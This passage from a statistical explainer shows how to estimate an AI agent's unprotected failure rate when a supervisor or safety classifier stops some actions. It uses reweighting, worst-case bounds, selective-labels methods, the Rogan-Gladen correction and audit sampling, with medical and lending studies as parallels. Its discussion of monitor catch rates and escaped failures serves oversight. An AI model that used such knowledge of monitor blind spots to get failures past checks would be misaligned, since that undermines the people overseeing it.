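| Expected failures in the log | 8.1 | 4 | 12.1 |
| Weight | 1/0.9 | 1/0.2 | |
| Weighted failures | 9 | 20 | 29 |

The log contains 12.1 failures on average. Dividing by the 830 tasks that ran gives about 15 failures per 1,000 tasks, which is half the true number. Weighting counts the 810 low-risk tasks as 900 and the 20 high-risk tasks as 100, which restores the mix of tasks there would have been without the supervisor and raises the estimate to 29 failures per 1,000 tasks.

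Reweighting corrects the failure rate only if different kinds of task get different weights. If the company gave all 830 tasks the same weight of 1/0.83, the weighted counts of failures and tasks would rise in the same proportion, and the rate would stay at 1.5%. *Informative Censoring* introduces the method with 100 hospital patients, of whom 80 go home before day 30, so each of the remaining 20 counts five times. But patients who were too ill to leave are a poor substitute for those who recovered, so the weights have to reflect the patients' condition.

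Weighting also makes the estimate less precise. In the example, each high-risk failure in the log adds five to the total, and the log has only about four of them. Over many repetitions the estimate would average 29, with a standard deviation of about 10. Over 90% of the variance would come from the high-risk tasks. Robins, Hernan and Brumback (2000), in *Marginal Structural Models and Causal Inference in Epidemiology*, warn that a few cases with very large weights can dominate an analysis. They recommend *stabilised* weights, which replace the numerator of 1 with the overall chance of remaining under observation. In the example that chance is 0.83, so the weights become 0.92 and 4.15. Stabilising makes no difference here, because the high-risk tasks still count 4.5 times as much as the low-risk ones. It helps when the analyst fits a model simpler than the data, such as a straight line relating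 risk to dose. Without such a simplification, Robins and colleagues point out, the instability reflects a lack of information in the data.

### A supervisor who knows more than the log

The weights in the example were correct because the log recorded everything that linked the supervisor's decisions to the risk. Suppose instead that the high-risk group has two halves that look identical in the log, but the supervisor can tell them apart, perhaps by recognising the name of a fragile database.

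| | First half | Second half | High-risk group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Share that would fail if left alone | 35% | 5% | 20% |
| Failures if nobody interrupted | 17.5 | 2.5 | 20 |
| Share the supervisor interrupts | 95% | 65% | 80% |
| Tasks that run to the end | 2.5 | 17.5 | 20 |
| Expected failures in the log | 0.875 | 0.875 | 1.75 |
| Failures after weighting by 1/0.2 | 4.375 | 4.375 | 8.75 |

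The supervisor still interrupts 80% of high-risk tasks, so the analyst still uses a weight of five. But the 20 tasks that ran are now mostly the safer kind, so the estimate for the group falls from 20 failures to 8.75. The estimate for all 1,000 tasks falls from 29 to 17.75, and more data would not correct the error. The analyst cannot detect it from the log, which looks just like the log of a company whose high-risk tasks fail 8.75% of the time.

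If the company had recorded the database's name, it could have used weights of 1/0.05 and 1/0.35 and recovered the 17.5 and 2.5 failures. Even then, the estimate would vary widely between batches. In about 41% of such batches, no task in the more dangerous half would both escape interruption and fail, so the estimate for that half would be zero. In most of the others, it would be 20 or more.

Robins and colleagues say that no method gives an unbiased answer when an unrecorded factor affects both treatment and outcome, unless the analyst makes strong additional assumptions. The later section on bounding the rate covers how far off the answer could be.

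### Tasks that never run

Weighting also needs *overlap*, also called positivity, which means that each kind of task must have some chance of running uninterrupted. If the supervisor interrupts every high-risk task, that chance is zero for high-risk tasks and their weight would be 1/0. The log contains 8.1 low-risk failures, which the weights correct to 9, but it contains no information about the 20 high-risk failures. An analyst whose software drops the high-risk group without warning would report 9 failures instead of 29. To avoid this error, the analyst can either report a rate for low-risk tasks only or find evidence about the high-risk ones elsewhere.

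Robins and colleagues give the example of studies of industrial chemicals, and advise against using weighting in them at all. Workers who are off work have no exposure, so the analyst has no exposed workers in that group to give extra weight.

Overlap is a serious problem for automated safeguards. A classifier that stops every action above a fixed score leaves no outcomes above that score to reweight. If the score alone determines the decision, the company can avoid the problem of unrecorded cues by logging the score. A human supervisor is less consistent and will sometimes let a dangerous task run, but may act on cues that no log contains. Weighting is therefore often impossible for the safeguards whose decisions are easiest to reconstruct. A company can solve this by deliberately letting a random share of cases through, and it then also knows the weights exactly.

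### Safeguards that act repeatedly

So far, each task has involved one decision about whether to intervene. In practice, a supervisor may step in several times, and each intervention may change what the agent does next. Robins and colleagues describe the same problem with the HIV drug AZT. Doctors were more likely to prescribe it to patients with a low count of CD4 cells, a type of immune cell, and the drug then affected the count. An analyst who ignores the later counts will compare sicker patients with healthier ones, but including them in an ordinary regression will remove part of the drug's effect, because some of that effect works through the count.

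*Marginal structural models* avoid this by using the later measurements only to calculate the weights. The weighted records then go into a model of the outcome under each possible history of treatment, for example

logit P(Y = 1 under treatment history a, given X₀) = β₀ + β_X X₀ + β₁a₁ + … + β_K a_K,

where logit is the logarithm of the odds, Y = 1 means that the bad outcome occurred, X₀ is what the doctor knows at the start, and each a is 1 if the patient is on treatment at that time and 0 if not. Setting every a to zero gives the risk without treatment. The model requires overlap and a record of everything that influenced both treatment and outcome. Patients who drop out of the study fit into the same scheme, with dropping out as a second kind of treatment.

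Sperrin, Martin and colleagues (2018), in *Using marginal structural models to adjust for treatment drop‐in*, applied this to patients who start a treatment after a doctor has predicted their risk. They first simulated groups of 10,000 patients, with one risk factor and one treatment recorded at two times. In one scenario, half the patients were on treatment at each time, and those with a worse risk factor were more likely to be. Sperrin and colleagues then compared how many patients would be treated under each model if the rule was to treat anyone whose predicted risk without treatment exceeded 40%. When treatment had no effect on the risk factor, the marginal structural model selected 29.2% of patients. A model fitted only to patients untreated at the start selected 14.9%, and one that ignored treatment selected 2.9%.

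They then used the records of 2,974,812 patients in England who were not taking statins at the start, 5.72% of whom began taking them during follow-up. The weighted model put 26.2% of patients above a ten-year cardiovascular risk of 10%, compared with 22.6% for an ordinary model. Among patients who never started statins, the ordinary model underestimated the odds of disease by about 10%, while the weighted model was almost exactly right. This result supports the weighted model less than it seems to, because Sperrin and colleagues argue that patients who remain untreated tend to be healthier than similar patients who start treatment. A model that correctly predicts everyone's untreated risk therefore need not match the outcomes of the patients who went untreated.

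In *PREVENT and PCE Models for Estimating ASCVD Risk Stratified by Statin Exposure*, Lee, Onwuzurike and colleagues (2025) studied 193,885 patients and found that PREVENT, a newer American risk calculator, also underestimated the risk of those who took no statins during follow-up.

### When the weighted answer is implausible

Simulations show that weighting works when its assumptions hold. A New Zealand study, *Making predictions under interventions* (Lin, Poppe and colleagues, 2024), gives a better sense of how it performs on real records. It used PREDICT-CVD, a group of 453,451 people whose doctors had assessed their risk of cardiovascular disease. The researchers estimated the effect of several interventions in three ways: by changing the relevant input to an existing risk model (for example, from "smoker" to "ex-smoker"), by weighting the records, and by taking the effect from published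 research, including reviews of trials. The table gives some of the relative risks, with 95% confidence intervals. A value of 0.75 means that the intervention reduces the risk by a quarter.

| Intervention | Published research | Weighting | Changing the model's input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping smoking | 0.73 (0.62–0.85) | 0.70 (0.20–1.20) | 0.63 (0.56–0.70) |
| Starting blood-pressure drugs | 0.73 (0.67–0.81) | 1.16 (0.69–1.62) | 1.12 (0.85–1.40) |
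| Starting lipid-lowering drugs | 0.75 (0.70–0.81) | 1.02 (0.43–1.58) | 0.71 (0.57–0.86) |

The three methods roughly agree about smoking. For blood-pressure drugs, weighting gives an estimated 16% increase in risk from treatment, whereas published research found a 27% reduction. Lin and colleagues call an increase implausible and say it almost certainly reflects differences between treated and untreated patients that the weights did not remove. The weights accounted for age, sex, ethnicity, deprivation, smoking, diabetes, blood pressure, cholesterol and other medication, but doctors presumably also considered things the database did not record. A company that missed similar differences when studying an agent might wrongly conclude that the agent's supervisor was causing the failures.

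Chance may also have played a part, since both weighted intervals for drugs include the published values. The weighted analysis could use only the 110,250 people who returned to their doctor within two years. Of these people, 29% had diabetes, compared with 5% of the rest, and the analysis needed a second set of weights to correct for such differences. Lin and colleagues also caution that the published effects may not be the true effects for these patients, because results from tightly controlled trials may not hold in ordinary practice.

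The *g-formula* is an alternative to weighting. It models how outcomes depend on treatment and patients' characteristics, then simulates a group in which nobody receives the treatment. Zugna, Destefanis and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting disease progression under a “treatment-naive” counterfactual scenario*, used it to estimate what would have happened to 709 Italian men with prostate cancer if none had undergone prostate removal. Within five years, 48 of the men developed metastases and 83 died of other causes, compared with 52 and 106 in the simulation. Although the model adjusted for age, other illnesses and social deprivation, it estimated that surgery reduced the rate of death from other causes by 61%. Zugna and colleagues attribute this to the selection of patients fit enough for an operation.

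This suggests a check for agent logs. If, after adjustment, a supervisor's interruptions appear to prevent network outages that the agent could not have caused, the adjustment has not made interrupted and uninterrupted tasks comparable, and its estimate of prevented failures is also suspect.

### Borrowing the effect of treatment from trials

An analyst who doubts the weights can take the effect of treatment from a randomised trial and use the records for everything else. Xu, Arnold and colleagues (2021), in *Prediction of Cardiovascular Disease Risk Accounting for Future Initiation of Statin Treatment*, did this with the records of 1,678,727 people in England, of whom 237,806 started statins during follow-up. They fitted a separate model for each age and sex. In each model, they split people's histories at the first statin prescription and assumed, based on published trials, that statins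 lowered risk by 25% from then on. They held that reduction fixed while estimating the effects of cholesterol, blood pressure and other factors.

The correction modestly raised the average estimated ten-year risk, from 17.3% to 18.5% for 65-year-old men and from 9.9% to 10.4% for women of the same age. The share of men above the 10% threshold for treatment rose from 55.6% to 57.1%. The choice of method may matter as much as the decision to correct at all, since the weighted model from Sperrin and colleagues estimated that statins reduced the yearly odds of disease by only about 10%. That estimate may be low because some patients did not take the pills, or because doctors prescribed statins to people whose extra risk the records did not show.

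In the accompanying article *Invited Commentary*, Sperrin, Diaz-Ordaz and Pajouheshnia (2021) note that taking the treatment effect from a trial removes the need for overlap and for a complete record of why patients were treated. But the analyst must then assume that the trial result applies to the new population. Xu and colleagues also treated the 25% as exact. The result is hard to check because they tested their models against outcomes they had adjusted using the same 25%, so the test would not reveal an error in that figure.

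The coding company can make the equivalent adjustment by dividing the residual rate by the classifier's miss rate, measured in a separate test. As with the bounds from a clean record, a small error in a low miss rate has a large effect. If the classifier catches 98% of failures instead of 99%, the estimated unprotected rate halves. The adjustment for statins is less sensitive. If they reduce risk by 20% instead of 25%, the estimated untreated risk of someone taking them falls by only 6%, from 1.33 to 1.25 times the observed risk.

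The commentary recommends using borrowed effects alongside estimates from the records. In the example of the supervisor who recognised fragile databases, the log would contain 9.85 failures on average, and weighting would raise this to 17.75. Suppose a separate test found that the supervisor stops 66% of failures. Dividing 9.85 by the remaining 34% gives about 29. The company could not tell which of the two estimates, 17.75 or 29, was wrong, but it would have a reason to look for a cue missing from its log.

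## Bounding the rate when the stopped cases differ in unknown ways

Reweighting works if stopped tasks would have failed as often as similar tasks that ran. An analyst who has no reason to believe this can still bound the failure rate by calculating the lowest and highest rates consistent with the log, then checking how much each further assumption narrows that range.

### When a decision determines which outcomes anyone sees

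Economists and computer scientists call this the *selective labels* problem. A judge learns whether a defendant will return to court only by releasing the defendant before trial, and a lender learns whether an applicant will repay only by making the loan. Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022) point out in *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* that the applicant must also accept the offer. An analyst may therefore have a good model of the lender's decisions and still not know why some applicants declined loans.

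According to *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018), a model trained on the visible outcomes estimates how people behave given that a human decision-maker has already selected them. This is narrower than what the model's users want to know.

Data from the German lender Kreditech illustrate how much stopped cases can differ from those allowed through. Kreditech gave loans to 1,967 applicants without scoring them, and *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019) reports that their default rate was 1.7 times that of applicants accepted in the usual way. Kreditech rejected about 31% of its other applicants. If the unscored group had the same mix of people, the rejected applicants would have defaulted about 3.2 times as often as the accepted ones.

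AI systems that screen their own actions have the same problem. *Does Scaling Toward AGI Depend on What System-1 Lets System-2 Execute?* (2026) discusses a design in which a fast component decides which proposed interactions to carry out and learns from the results. If it wrongly gives a proposal a low score, it blocks the proposal, so there is no result to correct the score.

### The worst case

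Suppose the coding company has audited every action that ran and found all 34 escaped failures, but knows nothing about the 4,165 stopped events. The unprotected rate is

P(failure) = P(failure | ran) × P(ran) + P(failure | stopped) × P(stopped).

The company knows everything on the right except P(failure | stopped), which must lie between 0 and 1. The rate is therefore between 34 per million, if none of the stopped actions was a failure, and 4,199 per million (34 + 4,165), if all of them were. These are *worst-case bounds*, which the economist Charles Manski introduced for missing outcomes in 1989.

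The width of the range is the share of actions stopped, here 4,165 per million. More months of the same data would not narrow it and would only make the estimate of the escape rate more precise. One month with 34 escapes is compatible with a long-run monthly average of roughly 24 to 48, and ten such months would narrow that to about 30 to 38.

Manski and Molinari (2020), in *Estimating the COVID-19 Infection Rate*, applied the method to Illinois. Only about 0.5% of people there had taken a test by 6 April 2020, so without further assumptions the range of possible infection rates was more than 99 percentage points wide. They then assumed that untested people were no more likely to be infected than tested people, because most tests went to people with symptoms or known contact with an infected person. This assumption, together with others about test accuracy, narrowed the range to between 0.1%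 and 51.7%.

The coding company has far more information, since it knows the outcome of 99.6% of actions. But failures are so rare that the other 0.4% could contain more than 120 times as many as it has seen. The equivalent of Manski and Molinari's assumption is that stopped actions are at least as likely to be failures as those that ran. This is reasonable, but it helps the company much less, because it raises only the lower bound, from 34 to 34.1. To reduce the upper bound, the company needs a limit on how many of the stopped actions could be failures.

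Even a wide range can be enough to make some decisions. A company that would accept 5,000 failures per million could remove the classifier without learning anything more. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, prove a similar result for comparing algorithms. They measure accuracy by the share of wrong decisions, and fairness by how equally two groups receive each decision. In some cases, the visible data are enough to construct an algorithm that is more accurate than the current one for both groups and no less fair, whatever the hidden outcomes are.

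### Limiting the difference between hidden and observed cases

Between assuming no difference and allowing any difference, an analyst can set a *hidden-odds limit*, written Γ. It caps how far the odds of failure in unobserved cases can differ from those in observed cases of the same recorded kind. The odds of an event with probability p are p/(1 − p). For cases of one kind, let p₁ be the failure probability among those that ran and p₀ the probability among those stopped. The assumption is

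1/Γ ≤ [p₀/(1 − p₀)] / [p₁/(1 − p₁)] ≤ Γ,

which means that

p₁ / [p₁ + Γ(1 − p₁)] ≤ p₀ ≤ Γp₁ / [1 − p₁ + Γp₁].

If half of the observed cases fail and Γ is 2, between a third and two-thirds of the hidden cases fail. When Γ is 1, stopped and unstopped cases of the same kind are equally likely to fail, which is the assumption behind the censoring weights. As Γ grows, the range approaches the worst-case bounds.

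The next table applies the formula to the coding company, treating all its actions as one kind.

| Γ | Largest share of stopped actions that could be failures | Upper bound on the unprotected rate, per million |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.003% | 34 |
| 2 | 0.007% | 34 |
| 10 | 0.03% | 35 |
| 100 | 0.3% | 48 |
| 1,000 | 3.3% | 172 |
| 1,216 | 4.0% | 200 |
| 10,000 | 25% | 1,094 |
| No limit | 100% | 4,199 |

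The true rate is 200 per million, so the range excludes it for every Γ below about 1,200. An analyst who chose a Γ of 10 because it sounded cautious would report that the agent fails at most 35 times per million without its classifier.

The required value is so large because the classifier is good at its job. If c is the catch rate and f the false-alarm rate, the odds of failure are higher among stopped actions than among the rest by a factor of

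[c/(1 − c)] / [f/(1 − f)].

If a classifier catches 83% of failures and has a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, the odds of failure are about 1,216 times as high among stopped cases as among the cases it lets through. If it caught 99% of failures with the same false-alarm rate, this ratio would be almost 25,000. Limiting the ratio to 2 or 3 might be plausible for loans, where rejected applicants are only moderately riskier than accepted ones, but not for a safeguard that selects strongly on risk.

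### Grouping actions by risk

A small Γ can be reasonable if the company first groups actions by a good risk score. Suppose it gives customers different thresholds, so that some actions run and others with the same score are stopped. The month's actions might divide as follows, though the company does not know the figures in the last column.

| Classifier's score | Actions that ran | Failures that escaped | Actions stopped | Failures stopped |
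|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 990,000 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Medium | 5,735 | 14 | 3,665 | 16 |
| High | 100 | 18 | 500 | 150 |
| Total | 995,835 | 34 | 4,165 | 166 |

Within each group, the odds of failure are now less than twice as high among stopped actions as among those that ran. The remaining difference might arise because customers with fragile systems choose stricter thresholds. The true rate is 200 failures per million. Setting Γ to 1 gives an estimate of 133, which is too low, and setting it to 2 gives a range of 88 to 204, which includes the true rate.

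The lower end of that range allows for stopped actions being safer than those that ran, which is implausible when a classifier chose which ones to stop. Rambachan and colleagues let the analyst set the two limits separately, although their limits apply to the probability of failure instead of the odds. If the company assumes that the odds of failure among stopped actions are between one and two times the odds among those that ran, the range becomes 133 to 204.

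Like reweighting, this method requires overlap, because there is nothing to multiply by Γ in a group where no action ran. If a single threshold had stopped all 600 high-scoring actions, anywhere from 0 to 600 of them could have been failures. De-Arteaga and colleagues consider such gaps normal under selective labels. In New Hampshire, for example, people arrested for murder may be ineligible for release before trial, so no judge has records of how they would behave if released.

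Groups with no observed failures cause a less obvious problem. If p₁ is zero, the formula makes p₀ zero as well, however large Γ is. A company that observed no failures would then conclude that its classifier had never stopped a real one. Mansouri (2026), in *Hidden Tails*, warns that such certainty deserves scrutiny, especially when the zero comes from a fitted model. The company can avoid this error by using an upper confidence limit for p₁. If 995,835 actions ran without a failure, the rule of three puts p₁ at no more than about 3 per million. With Γ at 1,216, the upper bound on the unprotected rate is then 18 per million, which matches the earlier rule-of-three bound for a classifier that misses 17% of failures.

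### Choosing the limit

The log does not determine Γ, so the analyst has to justify a value on other grounds. Mansouri suggests asking experts for a range of probabilities and converting it to a value of Γ. If 10% of observed cases fail and an expert thinks the rate among stopped cases is between 5% and 20%, Γ must be at least 2.25. Experts may find it easier to judge whether 4% or 40% of the classifier's stops are justified than whether 1,000 is a sensible odds ratio.

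A pilot study can also supply the limit. The company would examine a random sample of stopped actions in each group, calculate confidence intervals for the failure probabilities of stopped and unstopped actions, and take the largest odds ratio those intervals allow. The sample needs to be random because cases chosen for looking interesting may not resemble the rest. Mansouri also notes that a limit calibrated on broad groups may not hold within narrower ones. For example, an average over all database commands could hide a much larger difference between stopped and unstopped commands that delete tables.

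Another approach is to calculate how wrong the assumptions would have to be to overturn the conclusion. Rambachan and colleagues did this with personal loan applications to an Australian bank. An analysis that ignored hidden differences suggested that the credit score they studied was more accurate for applicants with higher incomes. They calculated the *breakdown* level, the amount of hidden difference at which the accuracy gap could disappear, so that readers could judge whether that much was plausible. The coding company could similarly report that its unprotected rate is below 1,000 per million unless more than 23% of stopped actions were failures, a claim reviewers could check without discussing odds.

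*Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) proposes a related calculation for public databases of AI incidents. If highly automated systems appear to cause harm RR times as often as others, an unrecorded factor can explain the whole difference only if it multiplies both the chance of high automation and the chance of harm by at least RR + √(RR(RR − 1)). If harm appears twice as often, this multiplier is 3.4. To measure how often a system fails, separately from how often a failure causes harm, the paper calls for either tests before deployment or logs of failures caught before execution.

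A *proxy outcome*, which is available for every case, can sometimes replace an explicit limit. For example, researchers have used credit card default as a proxy for default on a mortgage the bank never granted. Rambachan and colleagues show how to calculate bounds if the proxy is as accurate for hidden cases as for observed ones. This assumption would be dangerous for the coding company. Almost all the actions that ran were harmless, so a proxy that classified every action as harmless would be right for more than 99.99% of them, but it would miss all 166 failures among the stopped actions.

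### "Hidden Tails" and the choice of cases to examine

Mansouri applies Γ to a model's largest errors instead of an average failure rate. The model predicts whether each case will have a bad outcome, and its *loss* L measures how wrong the prediction was. *Conditional value-at-risk*, or CVaR, is the average loss in the worst tail, such as the worst 5% of cases. If the tail contains a fraction β of cases, its formula is

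CVaR = min over η of { η + E[max(L − η, 0)] / β },

where η is a candidate cutoff for the tail.

When an outcome is hidden, the analyst can still calculate the loss under either outcome. To find the upper bound on CVaR, the analyst assigns the outcome with the larger loss the highest probability that Γ allows, and to find the lower bound, the lowest. In one of Mansouri's examples, a model predicts a 20% chance of a bad outcome for every case, so its squared-error loss is 0.64 if the outcome is bad and 0.04 otherwise. Half the outcomes are visible, and a third of those are bad. If Γ is 2, between 20% and 50% of the hidden outcomes are bad, and the average loss in the worst half of all cases is between 0.36 and 0.54. Mansouri proves that every value in a range calculated this way is consistent with the data and the limit set by Γ, so only more information or a stronger assumption can narrow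 the range.

The method separates this ambiguity from sampling error. In simulations with Γ set to 2, increasing the sample from 1,000 to 100,000 cases reduced the average width of the full interval from 0.614 to 0.147. The part due to hidden outcomes stayed at 0.095, which was most of the interval at the larger sample size, so more sampling would have narrowed the interval only a little further.

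Mansouri also took 53,367 loans with known repayment outcomes and hid about 55% of the outcomes in a way that depended on whether the borrower repaid. The hidden and visible odds differed by a factor of up to 3. With no difference assumed, the method ranked the prediction models in all 120 comparisons and got 16 wrong. With the correct limit of 3, which nobody would know in practice, it ranked 37 of the 60 pairs correctly for the worst 5% of losses and left the other 23 undecided.

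The same loans served to test a rule for choosing which hidden outcomes to reveal. The rule ranks cases by

(highest allowed probability − lowest allowed probability) × (difference in loss between the two outcomes) / cost of revealing the case.

This formula counts only the part of the loss above the tail cutoff. Revealing about 16% of the hidden outcomes by this rule removed a median of 61% of the ambiguity, compared with 16% for random selection. Choosing the cases the model was least certain about removed none of it. When a model predicts a probability near 50%, its loss is about the same whichever outcome occurs, so learning the outcome reveals little about its largest errors.

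For an overall failure rate, each failure counts equally, so the rule is to examine the cases with the widest range of possible failure probabilities relative to the effort of examining them. In the grouped example with Γ at 2, the bounds differ by 116 failures per million, and the 500 stopped actions with high scores account for about 103 of those. Examining those 500 actions, which are 12% of all stops, would remove almost 90% of the gap if the company could establish what each action would have done.

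That condition is much harder to meet for an AI agent than for Mansouri's loans, whose outcomes already existed and had only been hidden. A stopped command never produces an outcome, so the company would have to rely on expert judgement or test the command in a copy of the environment. Mansouri tested the method on loans, simulated populations and an example built from diabetes data, not on AI safeguards.

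### Strict and lenient reviewers

If several reviewers decide which tasks to stop, the differences between them can narrow the bounds without anyone examining the stopped tasks. A task that a strict reviewer stopped might have run under a lenient one. Suppose the company randomly assigns 10,000 overnight tasks to each of three reviewers and later finds every failure among the tasks that ran.

| Reviewer | Tasks stopped | Failures that escaped | Worst-case bounds per 10,000 tasks |
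|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 500 | 10 | 10–510 |
| Lenient | 50 | 60 | 60–110 |
| Careless | 300 | 80 | 80–380 |

Because tasks were assigned to reviewers at random, all three sets have the same underlying failure rate, apart from chance. The rate must lie within all three ranges, which leaves 80 to 110 per 10,000. The upper bound of 110 comes from the lenient reviewer, who stops very few tasks, and the lower bound of 80 comes from the careless reviewer, who stops many harmless tasks and misses most failures. Combining the records without noting who reviewed each task would give a wider range of 50 to 333 per 10,000.

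Chen, Li and Mao (2025), in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*, prove that this procedure, applied within each recorded kind of case, gives the narrowest range the data support. It requires that:

- assignment to reviewers is random, at least among cases of the same recorded kind;
- reviewers differ in how readily they stop cases;
- the choice of reviewer affects what anyone observes only through the decision to stop a case or let it run.

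The last condition could easily be false for an AI agent. If the lenient reviewer also gives the agent helpful advice, fewer of that reviewer's tasks will fail, and the upper bound may be too low. Ranges that do not overlap suggest that one of the conditions is false. With dozens of reviewers and few tasks each, the highest lower bound and the lowest upper bound will partly reflect chance, so the combined range will tend to be too narrow.

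The standard formula for estimating a single rate from two reviewers divides the difference in escaped failures by the difference in tasks allowed to run. For the lenient and strict reviewers this gives (60 − 10)/(9,950 − 9,500), or 11%, which is ten times the upper bound. The 11% describes the extra tasks that the lenient reviewer let through, not tasks in general. Chen and colleagues show that the formula is right only if the reviewers' disagreement about a task is unrelated to its hidden risk, which is unlikely when they are trying to stop dangerous tasks. In their experiments on home loans with ten simulated loan officers, classifiers trained with the bounds did better than those trained with the single estimate, even when the assumption behind that estimate held. They suggest that the ratio may be too hard to estimate reliably.

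Comparing reviewers provides no outcomes for a kind of task that all of them stop. For such cases, De-Arteaga and colleagues propose treating the experts' unanimous prediction as the true outcome, assuming that experts who consistently agree are usually right. They tested this on calls to a child-welfare hotline, where staff decide which reports to investigate. The assumption would be a poor one for the coding company's classifier, which may stop the same harmless command every time it appears.

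## Counting what a detector stops, misses and wrongly flags

A company that has measured how often its classifier misses failures and how often it raises false alarms can try to estimate the number of failures from the number of alarms. Rogan and Gladen published the standard formula for this in 1978, to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test.

### The Rogan-Gladen correction

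Write p for the unprotected rate, c for the catch rate, f for the false-alarm rate, and a for the share of all actions that the classifier stops. Every stop is either a failure it caught or a false alarm, so

a = cp + f(1 − p),

and solving for p gives

p = (a − f) / (c − f).

In the coding company's month, the classifier stopped 4,165 of 1,000,000 actions. The formula gives (0.004165 − 0.004)/(0.83 − 0.004), or 200 per million. That is the right answer, but it comes from subtracting two nearly equal numbers. If the company believed that the false-alarm rate was 0.41% instead of 0.40%, its estimate would fall to about 80 per million, and at 0.42% it would be negative. An error in the catch rate matters much less. Using 70% instead of 83% only raises the estimate to 237 per million.

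Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, give a formula for the variance that separates the sources of error:

Var(p) ≈ [a(1 − a)/n + p²c(1 − c)/m + (1 − p)²f(1 − f)/r] / (c − f)²,

where n is the number of actions, m the number of known failures used to measure the catch rate, and r the number of known harmless actions used to measure the false-alarm rate. Suppose the company has test sets as large as Anthropic's, with 52 failures and 10,000 harmless actions.

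| Source of error | Standard error, failures per million |
|---|---|
| Chance variation in the number of stops | 78 |
| Catch rate measured on 52 failures | 13 |
| False-alarm rate measured on 10,000 harmless actions | 764 |
| All three together | 768 |

An estimate of 200 with a standard error of 768 is useless. To reduce the largest term to 50, the company would have to run the classifier on about 2.3 million actions it knew to be harmless, more than two months of traffic. The term of 78 would remain even if the company knew both error rates exactly, because the number of false alarms varies by chance from month to month.

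The correction can fail even for a fairly common condition if it is based on few labelled cases. Edwards and colleagues apply it to a survey in East Africa, in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3%) tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. In a separate study the test had detected 208 of 221 infections and wrongly flagged one of 32 uninfected people. The corrected prevalence is 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. If the test had wrongly flagged two of the 32, the corrected prevalence would have been negative.

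Researchers now use the same formula for AI judges, models that grade the output of other models. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) proposes a way to divide a labelling budget between positive and negative examples to shorten the interval. With this method, the coding company would use nearly all of its budget on harmless actions. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used a judge to check whether the items that models recommended were in a catalogue. In its film data, it estimated one of the judge's error rates from three labelled examples, and three of the four corrected rates were negative.

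A negative estimate means that the alarm count and the assumed error rates are inconsistent, either by chance or because the error rates are wrong for these data. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) sets negative estimates to zero, as is common. But a coding company that did this with a false-alarm rate of 0.42% would report no failures in a month that had 200. An interval is more informative. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) drew 200,000 sets of plausible values for the alarm rate and both error rates, and applied the correction to each. The resulting interval included zero, and the paper concluded that the correction could not support a headline result. This approach also allows for the possibility that a detector misses some failures even if it missed none in a small test.

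*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns of a different instability. When c and f are close together, the formula divides by a number near zero. The coding company's classifier avoids this because its c and f are far enough apart.

The formula cannot correct the count from a detector that never raises an alarm, because when a is zero it gives zero or a negative number whatever the catch rate. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied an agent that takes food and drink orders. The agent's automated quality gate reported no failures in a batch of 100 test conversations in which human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. The gate responded only to crashes, missing replies and a few fixed checks. An AI judge in the same system had written notes about suspected bugs in 125 of 220 conversations, but the gate never used those notes. Reading a sample of them would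 have revealed far more than adjusting the gate's count.

### Labelling a sample of the stops

The coding company can avoid depending on the false-alarm rate by checking how many of its stops were real failures. Suppose an engineer labels a random 1,000 of the 4,165 stopped actions and judges that 40 were failures.

| Step | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Share of stops that were failures | 4.0% | 3.0–5.4% |
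| Failures among all 4,165 stops | 167 | 123–225 |
| All failures, if the catch rate is exactly 83% | 201 | 148–271 |
| All failures, if the catch rate comes from a test on 52 failures | 201 | 145–280 |

The estimate is now precise enough to be useful. The engineer has counted the false alarms in the sample, so the company no longer subtracts a guess. The small test set for the catch rate adds little to the width of the interval, and labelling all 4,165 stops would narrow it to about 183–236.

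The engineer's mistakes now matter more than the classifier's. An engineer who wrongly labels 1% of harmless stops as failures will report about 50 failures instead of 40, which raises the final estimate by a quarter. The company can apply the Rogan-Gladen correction to the engineer's labels, and it works much better here because failures make up 4% of the stops instead of 0.02% of all actions. The correction requires some cases whose status is certain, and it is hard to tell whether a stopped action would really have done harm.

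Engineers may also defer to the classifier. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* acknowledges that its labelling form displayed the judge's verdict, which makes labellers more likely to agree with it. The company should hide the verdict and mix in some actions that ran, because an engineer who knows that every action in the sample was stopped can infer the verdict.

### Searching the actions that ran

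The classifier let 995,835 actions run, and 34 of them were failures. An audit of 10,000 of these actions, chosen at random, would contain 0.34 failures on average and would find none 71% of the time. By the rule of three, finding none would still be consistent with up to about 300 escaped failures in the month. If the audit found one, the estimate would be about 100 escaped failures.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* considers PPI++, one way of combining a small labelled sample with a detector's verdicts on everything else. The method draws the sample from all actions, then adjusts the sample's failure rate according to whether the detector raised alarms more often in the sample than overall. The more strongly alarms correlate with failures, the more this adjustment reduces the variance of the estimate. In the coding example the correlation is only about 0.18, because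 most alarms are false, so the adjustment would reduce the variance by about 3%.

Choosing which actions to audit helps far more. Suppose 30 of the 34 escapes are among the 1% of allowed actions with the highest classifier scores. Auditing half of that group, or 4,979 actions, would find 15 escapes on average. Each counts twice because only half the group was audited, so the estimate for the group would average 30. This is a *stratified* audit, which samples some groups more heavily than others and weights each finding by the inverse of its chance of selection.

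With Claude Code's two-stage classifier, the company could search for escapes among the actions that the fast first stage flagged and the slower second stage then allowed. At Anthropic's published error rates, this group would contain about 81,000 of the company's actions, including about 21 of the 34 escapes. About one in 3,900 of these actions would be an escape, compared with about one in 70,000 of the actions that the first stage passed.

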